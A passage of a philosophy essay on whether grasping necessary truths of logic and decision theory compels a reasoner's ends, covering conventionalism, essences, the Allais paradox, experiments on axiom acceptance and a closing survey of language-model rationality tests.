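1. If the truth of 2 + 2 = 4 depends on God, it would not be true that 2 + 2 = 4 if God didn't exist.
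2. But it would still be true.
3. So its truth doesn't depend on God.

We can replace "2 + 2 = 4" with a necessary moral truth, such as "betrayal is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels what is wrong with it." The argument is meant to work whether a theist thinks morality depends on God's commands or on his goodness.

The argument faces a problem because Anderson and Welty think that God exists necessarily. If so, the second step is about what would be true in an impossible situation. According to the standard theory of conditionals, everything would be true if something impossible were the case. So 2 + 2 would be 4 if there were no God, but it would also not be 4, and the conclusion doesn't follow. Some philosophers reject the standard theory. If those philosophers are right, Anderson and Welty could deny the second step, because they think that without God there would be no truths.

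The article treats the second step as obvious to anyone who understands it. That step does seem more obvious than the claim that laws of logic are thoughts, so the argument gives undecided people some reason to doubt that arithmetic depends on God. The argument is unlikely to persuade a theist who already accepts that laws of logic are thoughts.

### Truth by convention

Bachelors are unmarried because of how we use the word "bachelor". In the 1930s Rudolf Carnap and A. J. Ayer explained the truths of logic and mathematics in much the same way. Warren, in *Logical Conventionalism*, defends a recent version, on which our rules for using words like "and", "not" and "if" fully explain the truths of logic. He doesn't think these truths describe the rules. If they did, they would be contingent, because people might have spoken differently. He thinks they are necessary because we use our own rules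 to describe every situation, including those in which nobody ever evolved to speak.

Quine (1936), in *Truth by Convention*, raised the most influential objection. There are infinitely many logical truths, so people can't have adopted them one by one. They would need general conventions, and Quine shows how to get "If time is money then time is money" from just three. One of the three says roughly that if P is true and "if P then Q" is true, Q is to be true. But to apply this to particular sentences, we have to reason as follows:

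- If these two sentences are true, that one is to be true.
- These two sentences are true.
- So that one is to be true.

This is *modus ponens*, the rule the convention was meant to establish. We need logic to derive logic from the conventions, and Quine refers his readers to Carroll's Tortoise.

Quine also considered the reply that people may adopt conventions through their behaviour and put them into words later, just as they speak long before anyone writes a grammar. He worried that "convention" would then be "an idle label" for the fact that people firmly accept logic. Warren takes up the reply and argues that following a rule of inference is a definite pattern of behaviour, which we can describe without calling the rule obvious. Golan, in *An Argument from Proof Theory against Implicit Conventionalism*, finds this still too imprecise. Some rules would add no new theorems to a logic even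 though we can't derive them from its other rules, and conventionalists haven't settled what to say about these.

If conventionalism is true, the grass-counter could in principle adopt different conventions, though Warren admits that people would find it very hard to change their most basic ones. Like other logical pluralists, he thinks we should choose the logic that best suits our interests. A man whose main interest is counting grass may therefore choose a logic that suits that interest.

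The grass-counter's critic would gain little by choosing the conventions instead, as Arthur Prior's invented word "tonk" shows. Its rules let us infer "P tonk Q" from any sentence P, and Q from "P tonk Q". Anyone who adopts them can start from "7 is prime" and prove both "the grass-counter ought to stop" and "the grass-counter ought to carry on". If any rules can make sentences true, both conclusions are true in the new language. But they don't tell him what to do, because "ought" can't mean in that language what it means in ours.

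Conventions about value needn't be as extreme as "tonk". Quine pointed out that we can use the same method outside logic, for instance by declaring that nothing is later than itself to help fix the meaning of "later". The grass-counter's town could likewise declare that a life spent counting grass is a waste, and anyone who denied it would be misusing the town's word. But the grass-counter could agree that his life is a waste in that sense and still ask what is wrong with that.

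### Rules for words and norms about ends

In *Norms and Modality*, Thomasson thinks that claims about necessity convey rules for using words and don't describe anything. In draughts, "Black always moves first" might be the other player's complaint, but "Black must move first" is plainly a rule. Similarly, when a child asks whether Aunt Sophie will always be a bachelor and her mother answers that bachelors must be men, the mother is teaching the child how to use "bachelor".

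This account explains necessity by means of norms, but they are norms for using words, so they help the critic less than they may seem to. In *Modal Normativism on Semantic Rules*, Sud gives one such rule, that we ought to apply "bachelor" only to things to which we apply "unmarried". This rule gives no bachelor a reason to marry. If the grass-counter does marry, he can comply by no longer calling himself a bachelor. People can also change such rules, and according to the review of *Norms and Necessity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thomasson holds that one use of talk about necessity is to renegotiate them. Astronomers changed the rule for "planet" in 2006, but this did not change Pluto itself.

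Even a rule for the word "ought" wouldn't require the grass-counter to intend to stop. Suppose Berry is right that nobody can normally mean "I ought to stop" without intending to stop. This norm about a word also concerns an end, because it forbids saying "I ought to stop" without that intention. But the grass-counter can obey it by not saying that he ought to stop. Like a wide-scope principle of logic, it rules out a combination but doesn't determine which part he must give up.

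Sud doubts that rules for words can explain necessity. Thomasson explains "necessarily, water is H₂O" by a rule that if our samples of water are H₂O, we ought to apply "water" only to H₂O. Sud replies that competent speakers also follow the rule that if grass is green, we ought to apply "green" to grass. Grass is green, so by the same reasoning it should be *necessarily* green, yet it can turn brown in a drought. In later replies to critics, Thomasson revises how she states the rules for cases like water.

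In "Morals and Modals" (1987), Simon Blackburn explains necessity in terms of our attitudes. He suggests that we call something necessary when we cannot make sense of the thought that it is false. He also presents a dilemma for anyone who explains necessity by citing some fact. If the fact is necessary, as God's existence is supposed to be, we still have a necessity to explain. If it is contingent, as our conventions are, the truth that depends on it seems to be contingent too.

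Blackburn thinks that moral judgements, too, express attitudes. Some people find it unthinkable to betray a friend, and this shapes their lives more than any theorem does, but it is a fact about those people. The grass-counter can easily imagine a life without counting grass, and he doesn't want it. If we tell him that such a life is necessarily better, then on Blackburn's view we express an attitude that we would keep in every situation we can imagine, but we haven't shown him that he must share it.

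### The natures of things

Mallozzi argues in *Semantic Rules, Modal Knowledge, and Analyticity* that to know what is necessary, we need principles about essences as well as knowledge of how to use words. The essence of a thing is what it is to be that thing. Kit Fine, who traces necessity to essences, argued in "Essence and Modality" (1994) that not everything necessarily true of a thing is part of its essence. For example, if Socrates exists, he must belong to the set whose only member is Socrates, but this is because of what it is to be that set, not because of what it is to be Socrates.

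The essences of sets and grass don't seem to bear on the grass-counter's values, but human nature might. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot compares a person without virtues such as justice to a wolf that shares the pack's food but doesn't join the hunt. The wolf is defective as a wolf, and in her view such a person is defective as a human being. If she is right, human nature sets a standard that the grass-counter may fail to meet, whatever he wants.

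He could still ask why he should want to be a good specimen of his kind, just as he could ask Smith why he should want what an ideal agent would want. Foot would answer that responding to such reasons is part of what makes a human will good, so he can't ask the question from a neutral standpoint. But he may doubt that his nature includes any such standard, and it isn't clear how to settle the matter. Ash and Clarke-Doane quote the philosopher Richard Cartwright, who complained in 1968 that the criteria for essences were too obscure to settle an embarrassing number of cases.

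### Accounts that add something about value

Descartes's account, the identification of God with goodness, and Foot's account of human nature would each have implications for what the grass-counter should value. The others would not, because Platonism about numbers, Sher's formal laws and Leibniz's account of God's understanding don't make anything good, and conventions, rules for words and attitudes allow him to keep his ends.

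But even the accounts that do add something combine a claim about value with a claim about necessity, and people can accept one without the other. A theist may believe that God is the standard of goodness and that 2 + 2 would have been 4 even if God had not existed. A follower of Foot may think that logic is a matter of convention. So the grass-counter could learn what makes theorems necessary and still have to ask whether God, or his own nature, gives him a reason to stop counting.

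## Experiments and surveys on how reasoners respond

The grass-counter and the Tortoise are imaginary, so whoever describes them decides how they respond to an argument. Economists and psychologists have tested real people by showing them that their choices break an axiom and letting them choose again. If understanding an axiom compelled people to obey it, nearly everyone would revise their choices. These experiments don't settle whether people who refuse to revise are irrational, because most people could be wrong about what reason requires.

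### Lunch in Paris

In May 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais and the American statistician Leonard Savage attended a symposium on risk in Paris. Savage presented a version of expected utility theory that became the standard account of rational choice. During a lunch break, Allais asked him to make two imaginary choices between gambles, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*. The sums vary from one telling to another. Weber, in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, uses these:

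- Gamble 1: $1 million for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The other choice is between:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. They don't want to risk losing a certain million, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, a 10% chance of winning feels much the same as an 11% chance, so they choose the larger prize.

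No set of utilities fits both choices. Let *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million.

1. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must have *u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1) + 0.01*u*(0).
2. Subtracting 0.89*u*(1) from both sides gives 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0).
3. Someone who prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 must have 0.10*u*(5) + 0.90*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0).
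4. Subtracting 0.89*u*(0) from both sides gives 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1), which contradicts step 2.

It doesn't help to say that a fifth million matters less than the first, because the contradiction arises whatever the three utilities are.

We can see which axiom is responsible by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
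|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

On tickets 12 to 100, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. Independence implies that those tickets shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. So anyone who chooses Gamble 1 should also choose Gamble 3.

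Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, breaking an axiom of his own theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he explains how he changed his mind. He ignored tickets 12 to 100 and asked himself whether he would swap a gift of the smaller prize for ten chances in eleven of the larger one. He preferred to keep the gift, so he stayed with Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He concluded, "I have corrected an error," though he still felt drawn to his first answers.

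*The Noble Savage* (The Big Questions, 2010) quotes a comparison that Savage used. A man buying a car is tempted to add a radio because $93.85 seems small compared with the price of the car. Then he thinks that if he already had the car, he would never pay that much for a radio.

Savage could also have satisfied the axiom by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and someone with more taste for risk might have done so. As wide-scope principles in logic do, the proof ruled out a combination, here Gambles 1 and 4, and his own preferences determined which one he gave up.

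Dietrich and colleagues point out that Savage didn't reason from the premise that rationality requires people to obey the axiom. Broome doubts that people can reason from believing that rationality requires something to meeting that requirement, and the Tortoise shows why someone might doubt it. Savage avoided the problem by looking at the gambles in a new way and finding that he wanted something different.

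Allais could reply that Savage's original preferences were right. Someone who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million, and may feel much worse than someone who gets nothing from Gamble 4. If we count "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a separate outcome, the contradiction disappears. Maurice defended his holiday choices in the same way, and both defences depend on whether it is reasonable to care about the difference between such outcomes. The table of tickets lists only sums of money, so we can't use it to answer that question.

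### Reading the other side's argument

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), they gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices with imaginary money. Those who broke the axiom then read an argument like Savage's for ignoring the shared tickets, and those who obeyed it read one like Allais's for valuing certainty. When they chose again, 17 of the 29 made the choices Allais had defended.

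In a second experiment, a different group of people read and rated both arguments before making any choices. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but most of their choices obeyed the axiom. So even people's own ratings of the arguments predicted their choices poorly.

Twenty-nine people making imaginary choices are not much evidence. Economists in Germany later repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real payments.

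| Before reading | Number of people | Obeyed the axiom afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the axiom | 87 | 54 | 33 |
| Broke the axiom | 60 | 32 | 28 |
| Total | 147 | 86 | 61 |

The arguments persuaded many people, but in opposite directions, so the number who broke the axiom hardly changed. At first, those who broke it were about as likely to choose the gambles corresponding to 2 and 3 as those corresponding to 1 and 4, but afterwards 50 of the 61 who broke it chose as Allais would have. Savage's argument seems to have worked best on people whose choices had no obvious rationale.

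This counts against the claim that understanding the case for independence compels people to obey it, though some participants may not have understood what they read. It is harder to conclude anything about whether reason requires people to obey it. Dietrich and colleagues discuss a definition by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, on which a person's behaviour is rational if they don't wish to change it after seeing it analysed. By that definition, the 28 people who read Savage's argument and still broke the axiom were choosing rationally, and the experiment does bear on what reason requires of them. But the definition also counts stubborn people as rational, along with people who missed the point of the analysis. Anyone who thinks a person can understand a good argument and wrongly reject it will want a different definition.

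### Endorsing the axiom first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow before showing them any conflict. Their 110 participants were mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The experiment covered six axioms, including transitivity and independence, and represented lotteries with prizes of up to $30 as coloured circles. Under the transitivity rule, if a participant chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C on their behalf. Participants could accept the rule or keep the choice for themselves, and either decision could affect what they earned.

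People might accept any rule an experimenter offers, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule to choose C over A. Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time.

The participants then answered 33 lottery questions that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to produce as many violations as possible. Of those who had accepted independence, 75% broke it at least once. Accepting an axiom evidently didn't help people follow it. Across all six axioms, people who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

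Finally, the participants saw each conflict on a screen and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% | 5% |
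| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Opposites of the axioms | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

Allais's choices break branch independence most directly. Under this rule, if two gambles share a part, replacing that part with the same alternative in both shouldn't change which one a person chooses.

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the axioms are mistakes by people's own standards. When participants resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they kept the axiom and changed their choices 79% of the time. But they left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved. Some participants may have been tired, since the share left unresolved was 31% at their first opportunity and 40% at their last, although this difference could be due to chance.

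In a larger online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 500 people and tested only independence and its opposite. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts with independence and 31% of conflicts with its opposite, so some may have been deferring to whichever rule was on the screen. Nielsen and Rehbeck think online participants pay less attention, which would make their answers noisier.

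The online participants also answered ten puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. People with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. If independence were a principle that better reasoners come to accept, we might expect the opposite pattern. However, these are only correlations, and a short set of puzzles measures just one part of reasoning well.

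### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Slovic and Tversky's results seem to support Allais, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's seem to support Savage. Part of the difference comes from combining the results for different axioms. People corrected violations of transitivity twice as often as violations of independence, and in the laboratory they left nearly half of their conflicts with independence unresolved.

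The designs also differ in what they can detect. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave nobody an argument for breaking independence. They asked people to reconsider choices that obeyed independence only if those people had accepted the opposite rule, as 14% of the laboratory participants had. That group changed their choices to fit the opposite rule in 24% of these conflicts. In the German experiment, everyone who obeyed independence read an argument for breaking it, and more than a third then broke it. Among those who began by breaking independence, a larger share were persuaded to obey it by Savage's argument (53%) than by Nielsen and Rehbeck's screens (34%).

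*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) draws a related contrast between experiments that introduce axioms in abstract terms and ones that confront participants directly with concrete gambles. An abstract rule about coloured circles sounds sensible, but participants aren't told that following it may mean giving up a guaranteed million. A concrete pair of gambles makes the million vivid and the general principle harder to see. Neither presentation is neutral, so we can't treat either set of answers as what people really think.

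Whatever the right explanation, these experiments all studied how people pursue money. None tested whether learning about an axiom changed what anyone wanted for its own sake.

### What philosophers and students believe about morality

Philosophers who study value have considered the arguments for much longer than an hour-long laboratory session allows. David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to give their views in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 took part. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

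The survey also included a question about practical reason, with Humean, Kantian and Aristotelian views as options. The Aristotelian view, like Foot's, connects reasons with living well as a human being. None of the three views received a majority.

This is good evidence that the existing arguments don't compel agreement, even among people trained to assess them. It doesn't rule out a better argument that nobody has found. A defender of compulsion might say that philosophers are protecting their reputations and teachers, though Smith found it hard to make that charge without assuming which side was right.

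The 62% figure for moral realism is harder to interpret. Someone who agrees with Street that realists can't explain why our moral beliefs would be reliable won't give the majority's view much weight. And a philosopher can be a moral realist without believing that everyone could discover the moral truth by reasoning, or that everyone who discovered it would be motivated by it.

Psychologists have asked people without philosophical training a related question. In *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008), Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave students statements about scientific facts, morality, social conventions and taste. A moral statement might be that it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday, and a statement about convention might be that it is wrong to wear pyjamas to a seminar. The students said how far they agreed with each statement. They then considered someone who disagreed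 with them, and said whether that person must be mistaken or whether it was possible that neither was mistaken.

The students treated moral statements as almost as objective as scientific ones and much more objective than statements about convention or taste. But their answers varied widely by topic, and they were far more willing to say that someone must be mistaken about robbery than about abortion or assisted dying.

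That variation makes it doubtful that the students were applying a general theory of morality. Someone might say that an opponent of bank robbery laws must be mistaken because almost everybody condemns robbery, but hesitate to say the same about abortion because thoughtful people disagree. A realist would say that both questions have right answers, even if one is harder. The experiment is evidence of how people think about moral disagreement, which helps us judge claims about what ordinary moral language means. It doesn't show whether the robber is reasoning badly, or whether he would stop if he came to agree with the students.

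### Language models

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models from several families on the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Some tasks gave the model a clear goal, while others left room for interpretation and tested only whether its answers were consistent with one another. The researchers scored each model by the proportion of its decisions that satisfied the axioms. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering consistently scored higher than models that didn't.

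Tak and colleagues then studied one small model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. One type of question offered it a certain sum or a gamble, such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. When the model reasoned first and had not been told what to aim for, it almost always chose the option with the higher average payout.

The four axioms don't require anyone to maximise average winnings, so reasoning from them alone would not have led the model to value doing so. Suppose a cautious person's utility is the square root of the sum they receive. The $5 has a utility of about 2.2 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so this person takes the $5 and still satisfies all four axioms. The model more likely behaved as it did because it learned from text in which people solve such problems by calculating averages.

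The researchers also changed the model's attitude to risk by changing its instructions. When they told it to feel even mild fear, it never gambled. When they told it to feel angry, it gambled more, even when the certain sum was larger than the gamble's average payout. Its score on the axioms fell only modestly with these prompts, so the model could be fairly consistent whether it avoided risk or sought it.

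Other tests give a mixed picture of how consistent models are. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reviews several of them:

- Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods at various prices. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, it averaged more than 0.997, better than people in comparable experiments. Andrews notes that a test with more goods and budgets would be harder to pass.
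- Wen (2025) found that models became much less consistent on tests like this when the prompt gave them a specialist role, such as "biotechnology expert".
- Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that models with circular preferences are open to money pumps.
- Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility but sometimes have unappealing goals.

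Andrews proposes training models to be consistent by penalising them when their choices violate an axiom. An advantage of this method is that nobody has to supply the right answers, since a computer can check whether some utility function fits the choices. But because the check only tests for this fit, a model whose choices pass it receives no penalty, however bad its aims. Andrews acknowledges this and recommends using the penalty alongside other ways of evaluating and training a model.
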